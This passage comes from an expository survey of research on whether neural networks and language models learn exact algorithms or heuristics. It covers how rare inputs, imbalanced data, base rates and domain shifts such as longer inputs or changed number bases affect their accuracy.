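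This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the single-dial experiments, where the distance between the two numbers affected one network's accuracy but not the other's. Nanda and colleagues' main ablation result holds on both accounts, since the network depends on a handful of frequencies in each. The accounts differ on how the network combines those frequencies, which matters for robustness because the Pizza, unlike the Clock, has weak pairs.

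Analysts can also miss an algorithm that is there, so failing to find one is poor evidence that a network has none. Networks that learned to *multiply* modulo a prime seemed to use a messy mixture of all frequencies. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they looked that way because the analysis used a tool suited to addition. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, or 5. Arranging the numbers by exponent revealed the same sparse structure as in networks that learned addition.

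### An exact procedure with a memorised step

Reverse-engineering can also suggest that a network follows a sound procedure in which one step works only for familiar values. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies automata, systems that move between a fixed set of states as they read a sequence of symbols. A light switch is a simple example. The task is to work out whether the light is on after 100 instructions, each either "toggle" or "do nothing".

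The obvious method updates the state 100 times, but a transformer with a few layers can't take 100 steps in a row. Liu and colleagues call a solution with far fewer layers than steps a shortcut. Such a shortcut can be exactly right, unlike the position rule that the star-and-moon network learned. Liu and colleagues prove that a suitable transformer can simulate any finite-state automaton with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. The transformer combines neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on, so 100 instructions take seven rounds.

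They then trained transformers on 19 automata, and the best of 20 runs got over 99% accuracy on each. For the light switch, a network can count all the toggles at once and check whether the total is odd. The check is the weak step, because the network has to learn separately whether each total is odd. Only about one in 30,000 random sequences of 100 instructions has fewer than 30 or more than 70 toggles.

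The errors fitted this account. Accuracy fell when toggles were more or less common than in training, and it fell sharply on longer sequences. The network also did poorly on totals it had rarely seen. A recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and updates a stored state, made no errors on any of these tests. Transformers that Liu and colleagues trained to write out each state in turn, while giving more weight to recent symbols, also made no errors.

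Liu and colleagues didn't fully reverse-engineer these networks, so the counting explanation is a well-supported hypothesis that hasn't been confirmed from the weights. If it is right, it is hard to say whether the network as a whole learned an algorithm or a pattern. Counting and then checking whether the count is odd is a correct algorithm, but the network fails because it learned the second step as a list of which counts are odd.

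### Language models that add

Language models are much larger than the modular-addition networks, and no one has reverse-engineered their arithmetic as completely. Still, their numerical heuristics appear to cause their answers. Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the units in Llama 3 that followed a given heuristic, such as responding when the first number is even. Accuracy, initially 95%, fell by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the heuristic applied and by less on others. They also found that about 200 units per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic.

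Problems that the model got wrong had slightly more relevant heuristics, on average, than those it got right, so the errors didn't come from a shortage of heuristics. Together, though, these heuristics gave the correct answer less support. Nikankin and colleagues also examined saved versions of another model, Pythia, from different points in its training. In the earliest version that could add reasonably well, heuristics already accounted for most of its ability to add. Unlike the trigonometric circuit, which replaced memorisation, they didn't replace an earlier method.

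The opposing view is that language models do use an algorithm. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers as helices, a shape that combines a straight line with circles, and add them with the Clock algorithm. Both studies include GPT-J, so researchers have again described the same network in two ways. The descriptions may be partly compatible. Nikankin and colleagues accept that language models use repeating numerical features, but regard them as one component among many. For instance, a unit that responds to even numbers could be computing its response from a number's position on a circle.

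More recent studies have tested whether models reuse the same mechanism in different settings. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama 3.1 uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. The paper argues that this gives some reason to trust the model on unseen cases, as long as the mechanism still operates and controls the answer.

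That is a big condition, and reuse doesn't show that the mechanism is exact. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) finds that heuristic units are also shared across symbolic sums, computer code and word problems. A bag of heuristics can therefore apply as widely as an algorithm and still produce wrong answers in every setting. These findings are also limited in what they show about carrying, because Nikankin and colleagues' models receive each number up to a certain size as a single symbol, not as the separate digits that the school method works on. A model that receives digits one at a time might add differently.

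### Proving that a network is correct

The controller of Reed and de Freitas's adding network is a recurrent network that passes a hidden state from each column to the next. On a sum longer than any they tried, that state could take a value that never occurred in their tests.

Cai, Shin and Song (2017) removed this dependence on length in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*. They kept the same type of network but changed the worked examples so that the adding program, after finishing one column, calls itself on the remaining columns. Each call starts with a blank memory, so the network processes each column as if it were the first, and its actions can depend only on the few symbols it reads during that call.

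This reduces infinitely many sums to a finite list of cases. Two digits and a carry can combine in only 200 ways, and the remaining cases cover moving to the next column and reaching the end of a number. If the network handles every case correctly and passes the rest of the sum on correctly, then by induction it gets sums of every length right.

To check the cases, Cai and colleagues start from a reference program *P* that is known to be correct. They work out the set *V* of all sequences of observations that can occur within a single call, choose problems that between them produce every member of *V*, and run the network *M* on those problems. The network passes if

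*M*(*i*) = *P*(*i*) for every *i* in *V*,

that is, if it always takes the same next step as the reference program. Their recursive networks passed for addition, quicksort, a variant of bubble sort, and topological sorting, which puts the points of a graph in an order that respects its arrows.

The recursive and ordinary networks both added correctly at every length tried, up to 5,000 digits, so these tests could not distinguish them. They differed only when Cai and colleagues cut the training data to five one-digit sums. The recursive network could then add long numbers built from those same digit pairs, and the ordinary one couldn't. The difference was obvious in bubble sort. After training on lists of at most two elements, the ordinary network sorted 6.7% of three-element lists and none with eight, while the fully recursive one sorted every list it was given, up to 90 elements. A version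 with only one of the three necessary recursive calls sorted 23% of three-element lists and none with eight.

A proof of this kind shows that the absolute claim can be true of a real trained network, but this network was given a great deal of help. The worked examples already contained the recursion, and ordinary code handled the scratch pad, the pointers and the record of which call was running, so the network only had to choose the next step. The method also requires a correct program to compare the network with, so it can't certify a procedure the network discovered itself unless someone first writes that procedure down.

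The proof also requires a list of cases short enough to check. Cai and colleagues note that this rules out tasks whose inputs are handwritten digits or recorded speech, because the number of basic cases could be enormous or even infinite. An adder that reads digits from photographs could follow the recursive program perfectly, but no one could prove it this way, because no one can list every possible picture of a 7.

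## Does learning the algorithm protect against data imbalance?

Training data can be imbalanced in at least three ways, and learning the algorithm doesn't help equally with all of them. A *rare class* is an answer that few training examples have, such as "tumour" when only one scan in a hundred shows one. A *rare input* is a case that seldom occurs, whatever its answer, such as a sum in which a carry passes through many digits. A *minority group* here means the examples on which a shortcut fails. If most boat photographs in a training set show open water, boats photographed against grass are a minority group for a network that recognises boats by their background.

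In principle, the correct rule handles rare inputs, since it covers them as well as common ones. It should also handle minority groups, such as objects photographed against unusual backgrounds, since it ignores the background. Rare classes are harder, because when the evidence is uncertain, the right answer depends on how common each class is.

### Why common cases should help with rare ones

There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. A network that memorised their products would have to see every pair in training, and a set of 10,000 random examples leaves out about 29% of them. Long multiplication splits each problem into four single-digit products. Only 100 of those exist, so the same 10,000 examples give a network an average of 400 chances to practise each one. A network that uses long multiplication is therefore prepared for 97 × 83 even if that pair was not in the training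 set.

Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found signs of this kind of sharing. They identified which documents in a sample of the training text had influenced the answers of two language models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Answers to different factual questions depended on mostly separate sets of documents, whereas a document that influenced the answer to one simple mathematical problem often had a similar influence on other problems of the same type. The most influential documents often showed how to reach a solution with a formula or computer code. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) tests the same idea by changing the training order, and found that models learned better from ordinary text, code and mathematics if they had first been trained on abstract, structured data.

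An algorithm shared between common and rare cases helps with the rare ones only if they need nothing extra. Sums with long carries need a step that most sums never use. Rare cases can also need their own facts. The method for comparing the areas of two countries is the same for every pair, but a network has to learn the area of Luxembourg from text about Luxembourg.

### Frequency effects in language models

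A model that has learned a procedure for multiplication should do about as well on numbers that are rare in its training text as on common ones. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues tested this in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), using GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and two smaller models. The training text of all three was public, so the researchers could count how often each number appeared in it. They then subtracted each model's accuracy on the least frequent tenth of numbers from its accuracy on the most frequent tenth.

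With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of multiplications right, and its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on numbers that were common in its training text than on rare ones. It got 88.2% of additions right, with a gap of 16.8 points. Even the rare numbers appeared there millions of times. Razeghi and colleagues do not claim that frequency caused the gaps. An obvious alternative explanation is that common numbers are often small or round, which could make them easier to multiply.

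The gap between common and rare numbers disappeared in one task, converting decades to years, where GPT-J reached 99.6% accuracy when given eight solved examples. Converting years to months remained hard, with 56.7% accuracy and a gap of 58.7 points even after 16 examples. Multiplying by ten only requires writing a zero at the end, a rule a model could easily apply to any number. But the gap has to be close to zero whenever accuracy is close to 100%, however the model gets its answers. Razeghi and colleagues therefore think the absence of a gap may be necessary for reasoning but is probably not sufficient.

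McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, compared common and rare versions of tasks that are about equally complex. One was the shift cipher, which encodes a message by moving each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common online. Julius Caesar used 3, and internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers. McCoy and colleagues told GPT-4 which shift to undo and gave it an example. It managed at least 50% accuracy on those three shifts and less than 3% on each of the other 22. Other tasks showed similar differences:

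| Common version | Rare version | GPT-4, common | GPT-4, rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo a shift of 3 | Undo a shift of 2 | 76% | 2% |
| Join the first letters of a list of words | Join the second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | Sort them in reverse | 80% | 32% |
| Write in Pig Latin, with the ending *-ay* | Do the same with the made-up ending *-uv* | 39% | 13% |

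Sorting numbers served as a control. Web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 did about equally well on both, at 82% and 80%. The ciphers are probably the cleanest comparison, because undoing a shift of 2 takes less counting than undoing a shift of 3. But frequency doesn't fully explain GPT-4's accuracy, which was higher on shifts of 1 and 3 than on 13, by far the most common shift in the web text that McCoy and colleagues counted.

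These results don't refute the claim that learning an algorithm protects performance on rare cases, because a model that can undo a shift of 3 but not a shift of 2 evidently hasn't learned to move letters back by whatever number it is given. They do show that success on the common version of a task is weak evidence that a model has learned the general rule.

The answer's own probability mattered as well. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages with a shift of 13 when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. It decoded "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users" as "Sorry, Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users". McCoy and colleagues explain this using Bayes' rule, by which

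P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

P(input | output), the *likelihood*, is how probable the coded message would be if a given sentence were the answer. P(output), the *prior*, is how common that sentence is in general. Only one sentence can produce a given coded message, so the likelihood of every other sentence should be zero and the prior should make no difference. But a model that estimates the likelihood imprecisely gives other sentences a nonzero likelihood, so the prior can affect its answer. Suppose its estimate favours "Annathon" over "Annabeth" by 100 to 1, but "Annabeth" is 1,000 times more common in text. The combined odds then favour "Annabeth", the wrong name, by 10 to 1. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if the models did this calculation, not that they actually do it.

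Some of these gaps have narrowed in models newer than GPT-J and GPT-4. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated several of the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained to work through problems in steps before answering. It did about as well on the rare versions of tasks as on the common ones, but it did worse on the rare versions when the tasks were harder, such as sorting words that all began with *i*. The probability of the answer also still affected accuracy, which on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. For acronyms, accuracy was 100% on first letters and 99.9% on second letters, but o1 wrote far more intermediate text for the second letters, so rare cases can be harder for a model even when it is equally accurate on them.

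More recent models can still fail badly on rare material. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80 programming problems to solve in different languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python and in JavaScript, but the most that any model solved in any of five obscure languages was nine. GPT-5.4 did this in Befunge-98 by revising its programs after seeing the error messages, and all nine problems were from the easiest group.

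Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose. Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, has over twenty times as many public code repositories as Befunge-98, yet GPT-5.4 solved at most five problems in it. In the three languages where models did worst, 70–100% of GPT-5.4's first attempts failed before the program could start. The model had barely learned these languages, so it couldn't use them to express whatever methods it had for solving the problems in Python.

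### Can imbalance keep a network from learning the rule?

The balance of the training data also affects whether a network learns the underlying rule at all.

One reason is the critical dataset size proposed in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. Memorising more examples requires larger weights, but applying the rule to them does not. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it favours memorising below the critical size and the rule above it.

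The theory predicts that a network can lose a rule it has already learned. In the experiments, networks reached 100% accuracy on the full training set, then continued training on only part of it. When that part was well below the critical size, accuracy on the examples left out collapsed, even though nothing in the smaller set contradicted the rule. The paper calls this *ungrokking*. Other networks, trained from the start on a dataset near the critical size, ended up with a partial solution.

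The boundary was less sharp than the theory suggests. Networks that had lost the rule settled at about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, while one that started from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach that level. The paper concludes that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because a network's starting weights and course of training affect which solutions it finds.

These experiments changed the amount of data rather than its balance, but the same reasoning plausibly applies to rare cases within a large dataset. In 100,000 random ten-digit sums, only two or three would have the long carries that the adder described earlier got wrong. It is easier for a network to memorise two or three exceptions than to learn a mechanism for passing carries along. A large dataset can therefore teach a network most of a rule but contain too few rare cases to teach the part that only those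 cases need.

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the data balance directly. They trained small language models, with 163 million parameters, to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Larger countries tend to get more mentions in text, so picking the more familiar name is a reasonable shortcut. It gives the wrong answer here because text mentions France more often than Brazil, although Brazil is larger.

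At intervals during training, Chan and colleagues checked whether a model's choices were best predicted by how often each name had appeared, its position in the question, or the countries' true areas. Frequency was the best predictor at first. The later stages depended on how much of the training text consisted of correct comparisons. At 0.01%, the models then favoured one position in the question and never learned to compare areas. At 0.1%, they also favoured one position before starting to choose by area. At 1%, they went almost directly from choosing by frequency to choosing by area.

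Chan and colleagues then evened out how often the countries appeared in the ordinary text, in the comparisons, or in both. When both were evened out, models started choosing by area earliest and did so most strongly, and the frequency stage nearly vanished. This is better evidence of cause than the earlier correlations, although evening out the mentions meant choosing different passages of text, so the subject matter changed too.

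Models that had learned to choose by area were still more accurate when the right answer was the more frequently mentioned country. This could be because the models compare all countries in the same way but learn each country's area separately. Another possible explanation is that the models still partly rely on the shortcut. Chan and colleagues judged what the models had learned by their answers rather than their weights, so their results don't settle which explanation is right.

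The same stages appeared in OLMo-2, a family of models trained on ordinary text without added comparisons. At the earliest checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, frequency best predicted its choices in 15 of 18 tasks, including eight of the nine that asked for the *smaller* value, where the more familiar name is usually wrong. On country areas, the models with 13 and 32 billion parameters eventually learned to choose correctly, but those with 1 and 7 billion never did. Greater size seems to have made up for sparse examples in this task.

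### Minority groups and large networks

Making a network larger can also increase its errors on minority groups, even as its average accuracy improves. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found this in networks much larger than they needed to be to fit their training data, when that data contained a *spurious correlation*. This is a link between a feature and the right answer that isn't causal, such as the link between water and boats.

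They trace this to a tendency to learn solutions that require memorising fewer examples. In a made-up set of 1,000 photographs of boats and cars, the background gives the right answer in 950 and the wrong answer in 50. The vehicle's shape is the proper basis for the answer, but it is too unclear to use in 100 photographs, spread evenly across both groups. To fit the training set, a network that goes by background has to memorise 50 exceptions, while one that goes by shape has to memorise 100, so a network with this tendency would tend to go by background.

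On new photographs, the background network is right 95% of the time overall but never on the minority group. The shape network gets the 90% of photographs that are clear right, and it guesses on the rest and gets half of those right. It also scores 95% overall, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't distinguish the two networks, even though the shape network does equally well on both groups.

Sagawa and colleagues found that giving the minority examples more weight during training failed in very large networks, but discarding most of the majority examples worked. In the made-up set, counting each of the 50 exceptions 19 times would give both groups equal influence, but the network would still have only 50 photographs to memorise. If the set were cut to 50 photographs from each group, a network going by background would still have 50 exceptions to memorise, while one going by shape would have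 only about 10 unclear photographs. The cut would discard 90% of the data. In an exact task, a designer can avoid this loss by generating new rare cases, as Quirke and colleagues did with long carries.

This explanation is encouraging for exact tasks, where the rule settles every case. If every shape in the example were clear, a network that went by shape would not need to memorise anything, and even a few exceptions would raise the error of a network that relied on the background. In noisier tasks, though, a shortcut can improve average performance. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a form of linear regression, that relying on a spurious feature can reduce the error on data like the training data. When it does, ordinary training does not discourage the network from using that feature.

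### When the right answer depends on base rates

For rare classes there is a limit that no amount of learning removes. Suppose a shadow on a scan is nine times as likely in patients who have a disease as in patients who don't. This *likelihood ratio* of 9 says how strong the evidence is. The probability of disease also depends on the *base rate*, meaning how common the disease is among the people scanned:

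odds after the scan = likelihood ratio × odds before the scan.

If 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people have a shadow on their scan, a shadow multiplies the odds of disease by 9. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disease, the odds rise from 1:1 to 9:1, a probability of 90%. In a screening programme where 1% have it, the odds rise from 1:99 to 9:99, a probability of 8.3%. Counting patients gives the same result. Among 10,000 people screened, 90 sick people and 990 healthy people would have a shadow, so 90 of the 1,080 people with a shadow would be sick.

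A network trained on the clinic's patients would correctly give a probability of 90% there. In the screening programme, the same answer would be more than ten times too high, even though the network still applies its learned rule without error. The answer can be corrected without retraining by multiplying the network's odds by the new prior odds and dividing by the old ones. Here that means multiplying the odds by (1/99) ÷ 1, which turns 90% into 8.3%.

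A defender of the absolute claim could reply that the true rule is Bayes' rule, which takes the base rate as an input, and that the network had learned only the special case where the base rate is 50%. That seems fair, but a single scan doesn't show how common the disease is among the people being scanned, so the network needs to get the base rate from another source.

Balancing the training data can create this problem. To teach a network what a rare disease looks like, a designer may train it on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients. The network's probabilities will then be right for a base rate of 50% and will need the same correction before anyone uses them for screening.

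A network that estimates probabilities correctly can still miss every rare case. If 1% of people have a disease, a scan must provide evidence with a likelihood ratio above 99 before disease is more likely than not. If no scan provides evidence that strong, the most accurate policy is to declare everyone healthy, which is right 99% of the time and finds no one who is ill. To avoid this, someone must decide how much worse it is to miss a disease than to raise a false alarm, and the rule for estimating probabilities does not include that decision.

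Exact tasks don't have this difficulty, because every wrong answer to a sum has a likelihood of zero and the right answer stays the same however rare it is. It was therefore a mistake for GPT-4 to favor common sentences when it decoded ciphers, but favoring the common diagnosis can be correct when a scan is ambiguous.

Correcting for the base rate also assumes that sick patients' scans look the same in both places, and that healthy patients' scans do too. If the screening programme uses a different scanner, the shadow may no longer be nine times as likely in sick patients as in healthy ones, and adjusting the base rate won't fix that.

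## Does learning the algorithm protect against domain shift?

A different scanner is one example of domain shift, and the argument for robustness doesn't apply equally to every kind. Suppose a network has learned addition by training on ten-digit numbers. It might then be given *longer inputs*, such as twenty-digit numbers, or, if it receives each number as a single quantity rather than a row of digits, *larger values* than any in training. It might also be given a *new surface form*, such as numbers written as words, or a *changed rule*, such as addition in base nine, where a column carries when it reaches nine.

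The argument covers longer inputs and larger values, because the rule for addition applies to numbers of any length or size. It covers numbers written in a new form, such as "forty-two", only if something first converts them to digits, and learning to add doesn't teach a network to do that. It doesn't cover a change to the rule itself, because a network that executes the old rule perfectly will get the new sums wrong.

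### Networks that keep working on larger inputs

Some of the strongest results on larger inputs come from networks that can perform only a few operations at each step. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) trained such networks on six graph problems, including shortest paths and breadth-first search, which explores a graph outward from a starting node. The training graphs had at most 16 nodes, but the networks got every test graph entirely right, including graphs with 1,600 nodes.

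An ordinary graph network trained on the same breadth-first search problems seems to do nearly as well if we count the nodes it gets right. It does much worse if we count the graphs it gets entirely right:

| Nodes in the graph | Nodes right | Whole graphs right |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 100% |
| 80 | 99.8% | 88.1% |
| 160 | 99.6% | 66.3% |
| 800 | 98.7% | 0.2% |
| 1,600 | 98.5% | 0% |

In a graph of 1,600 nodes, a 1.5% error rate means about 24 nodes are wrong. Whether this network has generalised therefore depends on whether the user needs every node to be correct or only most of them.

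Rodionov and Prokhorenkova placed three restrictions on their networks. Each node is always in one of a small, fixed set of states. At each step, it receives a message from exactly one neighbour. The network keeps numbers such as edge lengths separate from the states, and uses them only for comparisons and a few simple operations. A node's next state therefore depends only on its current state and one message, so the number of possible cases is finite. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked these cases by hand, which let them guarantee correct answers on graphs of any size, much as Cai and colleagues did for their recursive adder. Without the fixed set of states, the network did no better than ordinary ones.

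As with the recursive adder, the training supplied most of the algorithm. It gave the network the correct state after every step, and the network didn't have to learn when to stop. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also tried breadth-first search without the intermediate states, and no network reached a perfect validation score. The best ones used their states to record how far each node was from the start. A network with *k* states could do this up to distance *k*, but made mistakes at greater distances. This is a reasonable way to search a small graph, so tests on small graphs wouldn't reveal the problem.

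The neural Harvard computer relies on an external memory instead. Its designers trained it on 11 algorithms, including searching, sorting and adding, gradually raising the difficulty to level 10, and then tested it up to level 1,000. On seven of the algorithms, all 15 training runs solved every test problem. All 15 runs also added ten-digit numbers perfectly, but only 12 did so with 100-digit numbers, and the other three got every sum wrong. The designers think some runs had learned to alter stored values slightly at each step, which did no harm on short inputs but accumulated on long ones.

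### Results on a broader set of algorithms

Networks with fewer restrictions still struggle when they have to handle many algorithms. The usual test is the CLRS benchmark, which takes 30 algorithms from a standard textbook. On most tasks, training inputs have about ten elements and test inputs have up to 64.

Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction*, raised an established network's average score on the CLRS benchmark from 83.63% to 88.41%. They gave it a more elaborate encoder, the part that turns the algorithm's current state into numbers for the rest of the network, and trained the encoder to fill in hidden parts of that state. The improved network scored about 95% on graph problems but only 61% on search problems. On string problems it averaged 75%, with a standard deviation of nearly 19 points across four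 runs, so its score depended heavily on the random seed.

These scores probably overstate the networks' reliability. Huang and colleagues tried hiding five proportions of the state and reported the best result. The scores also include partial credit for partly correct answers, so the share of problems solved without mistakes could be much lower, as it was in breadth-first search.

In *Open-Book Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2025) improved results on most CLRS tasks by letting networks consult training examples while solving a new problem. The technique is useful, but the improvement suggests that the original networks hadn't fully learned the procedures, since someone who knows how to sort a list doesn't need to look at other sorted lists.

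A low score on a CLRS task doesn't show that neural networks can't learn it. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova compared two networks on depth-first search in graphs of 64 nodes. The established network that Huang and colleagues later improved scored 48%, while the network with fixed states scored 100%. But the fixed-state design can't yet express every algorithm in the benchmark, so nobody has shown that the approach works for all 30.

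The kind of memory a network has also limits which rules it can learn. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks. The Chomsky hierarchy classifies tasks by the memory they require. Tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory are called regular. For example, working out whether a light is on after a series of toggles takes one bit, however long the series is. Checking that nested brackets of several kinds match requires a stack, which stores the open brackets in order and grows with the nesting.

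Plain recurrent networks and transformers failed to generalise on non-regular tasks. LSTMs, recurrent networks with a more elaborate internal memory, could also handle tasks that need a counter. Only networks with a structured memory, such as a stack or tape, generalised on the harder classes of task. In some cases, a network fitted its training data perfectly but didn't generalise usefully, however much data or training it was given. Delétang and colleagues limit these conclusions to the tasks they tested. Still, the results are a serious problem for the learnability premise, because more examples can't help a network that has nowhere to store the information the algorithm requires.

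### Why a transformer's attention spreads out

A transformer can learn to pick out the right item from a short list and lose this ability on a longer one, even though the rule for picking hasn't changed. The cause is the *softmax* function, which turns the scores that attention gives to items into weights that add up to 1:

weight of item *i* = e^(score of *i*) / Σ e^(score of *j*), with the sum running over all *n* items.

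Suppose a network has to find the largest number in a list and has learned to give that number the highest score. Ideally the number would get a weight of 1 and everything else would get 0. If the scores span a range *D*, the best case is that every other item has a score exactly *D* lower. The largest weight is then

e^D / (e^D + *n* − 1).

With *D* = 5, the right item gets 95.5% of the weight in a list of 8 items but only 12.7% in a list of 1,024. It still has 148 times the weight of any other item, but the other 1,023 together have 87.3%. The next part of the network receives only the weighted sum, and the right item makes up only about an eighth of it. Real lists are usually worse, because some wrong items score close to the highest.

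The network can't solve this by giving ever higher scores. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024), Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues prove that if a transformer has a finite vocabulary and attends to its whole input, its scores stay within a fixed range, so every attention weight must shrink towards zero as the input grows. Their general bound, e^D/*n*, is simpler and slightly looser than the formula above. They also trained a small network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 items. Its attention was sharply focused at those sizes but spread out as they repeatedly doubled the set size. Yan and colleagues had noticed similar spreading in 2020 in transformers trained to execute algorithms.

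How soon this matters depends on *D*. Veličković and colleagues measured it in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, while the model read about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of computer code. Across the model's attention heads, the units that each compute one set of weights, *D* averaged 5.69 and reached 14.78. By the formula above, a head with the average *D* can give a single token a weight of at most 7% at that length. The head with the largest *D* could still give one token more than 99%, and its limit would drop to 50% only at about 2.6 million tokens. Under the theorem, every such model must eventually lose focus as inputs grow, but a particular model may never be given inputs long enough for that to happen.

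One remedy is to divide all the scores by a number below 1, called the *temperature*, before applying softmax. Halving the temperature doubles *D* from 5 to 10, which raises the limit at 1,024 items to about 95.6%. Veličković and colleagues propose adjusting the temperature to the input, but call this an ad hoc fix. Lowering the temperature sharpens attention on whichever item has the highest score, which may be the wrong item on long lists. Another option is to avoid softmax. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova do this at test time by allowing one message per node, and Hashemi and colleagues do it with tropical attention.

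### Sporadic errors on rare patterns

A network can also fail on inputs that are no longer than those it was trained on, contain no new symbols and follow the same rule. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* with a task that requires remembering a single bit. Each sequence is a series of "write", "ignore" and "read" instructions, each followed by a 0 or a 1. The bit after "read" must match the bit after the most recent "write". For example, the right answer after "write 1, ignore 0, ignore 0, read" is 1.

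In the training sequences, 80% of the instructions were "ignore". The researchers tested the networks on sparse sequences, with 98% "ignore", and on dense ones, with 10%. All the sequences had 512 symbols, so only the frequency of each pattern changed, but it changed a lot. The chance that the 50 instructions before a given read are all "ignore" is about 1 in 70,000 in training and 36% in the sparse test. Liu and colleagues' published training set has 16 million sequences, so it should still contain several thousand such cases.

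The transformers could look perfect on new sequences with the training frequencies, but made scattered errors on both the sparse and the dense test. The number of errors varied between random seeds, and even between points in the same training run. A one-layer LSTM trained on a twentieth of the data made no errors in any of 100 runs. A two-layer transformer can in principle do the task too, so the errors came from what the transformers learned rather than what they could represent.

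Attention that spreads out over long distances might explain the errors on sparse sequences, but not those on dense ones, where the answer is usually only a few symbols back. In dense sequences, the network has to pick the latest of many "write" instructions. Liu and colleagues show in a simplified model that attention can concentrate on the wrong one unless the weights satisfy an exact condition. Training methods that sharpen attention cut the errors roughly tenfold, but none of the methods they tried removed all of them.

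Occasional errors in remembering one bit matter because many algorithms depend on doing this repeatedly. For instance, a carry in addition is a stored bit. If a calculation reads a stored bit 1,000 times and each read has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, about 9.5% of calculations will contain an error. Liu and colleagues also tested language models with around 10 billion parameters on versions of the task in ordinary language. The models could do the task after seeing examples, but made rare errors that became more common as sequences got longer.

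Like the adder that loses long carries, these networks followed the rule almost everywhere but failed on patterns that a shift could make common.

### Larger values and new surface forms

Large numbers can cause errors in a network when the numbers themselves determine which items it combines. *Positional Attention* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and colleagues, 2024) changes the transformer so that its attention depends only on the items' positions in the list.

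This is enough to find the smallest of eight numbers, for example. The network can compare the numbers in neighbouring pairs, then compare the four winners, then the last two. The same positions are compared whatever the numbers are. Each comparison can also work at any scale, because

min(*a*, *b*) = *a* − max(0, *a* − *b*),

and many neural networks are built from units that compute max(0, *x*). A standard transformer can approximate the minimum in one layer by giving the smallest number the most weight, but the size of its error may depend heavily on the size of the numbers.

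Back de Luca and colleagues trained both types of network on numbers between −2 and 2, then tested them on wider ranges. On all five tasks, which included sorting and running totals, the positional network's error stayed much steadier as the numbers grew. They suggest that the design worked because its structure matched the algorithms for these tasks. The networks may still have been inexact, because a steady error isn't necessarily zero.

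The same design makes other shifts harder. Its input length is fixed, so it can't be used on longer lists without further work. It also did poorly on a task that requires repeatedly finding an earlier occurrence of a symbol and reading what came after it, where the position to look at depends on the symbols themselves. Standard transformers also did poorly on this task when the test used letters that Back de Luca and colleagues had kept out of training. The rule was the same for every letter, so this is a failure on a new surface form.

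The results were better in a task that mixed text and numbers. The networks read a list of labelled values and had to find, for instance, the smallest value among four named categories. The categories were numbered 1 to 20 in training and 21 to 40 in the test, and the test values were up to ten times larger. The positional network again did better than the standard one. Because the labels and the values changed together, the test doesn't show how much each contributed to the errors.

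The neural Harvard computer could apply learned algorithms to new surface forms, but only with its designers' help. After learning to sort binary numbers, it sorted decimal numbers with no further training of the sorting procedure. A planning procedure it had learned on a box-pushing puzzle also worked on sliding puzzles and on a robot arm that rearranged stacks of boxes. For each new setting, however, the designers had to adapt the parts that read and manipulated the data. A network that must read its own inputs, from images for example, doesn't have this help.

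### When the rule changes

In base ten, 25 + 36 is 61, but in base nine it is 62. The units add up to eleven, which is one nine plus two, so we write 2 and carry 1. People can make this adjustment if they understand why columns carry, but not if they have learned only to carry at ten.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tests language models on two-digit sums in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. Bases 8 and 16 are fairly common in computing, while 9 and 11 are rare, so comparing them helps show whether familiarity matters. A separate test checks that the model knows how each base works by asking which number comes next. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) reports that the models understood the instructions but performed consistently and substantially worse on this and other tasks with changed rules than on the ordinary versions.

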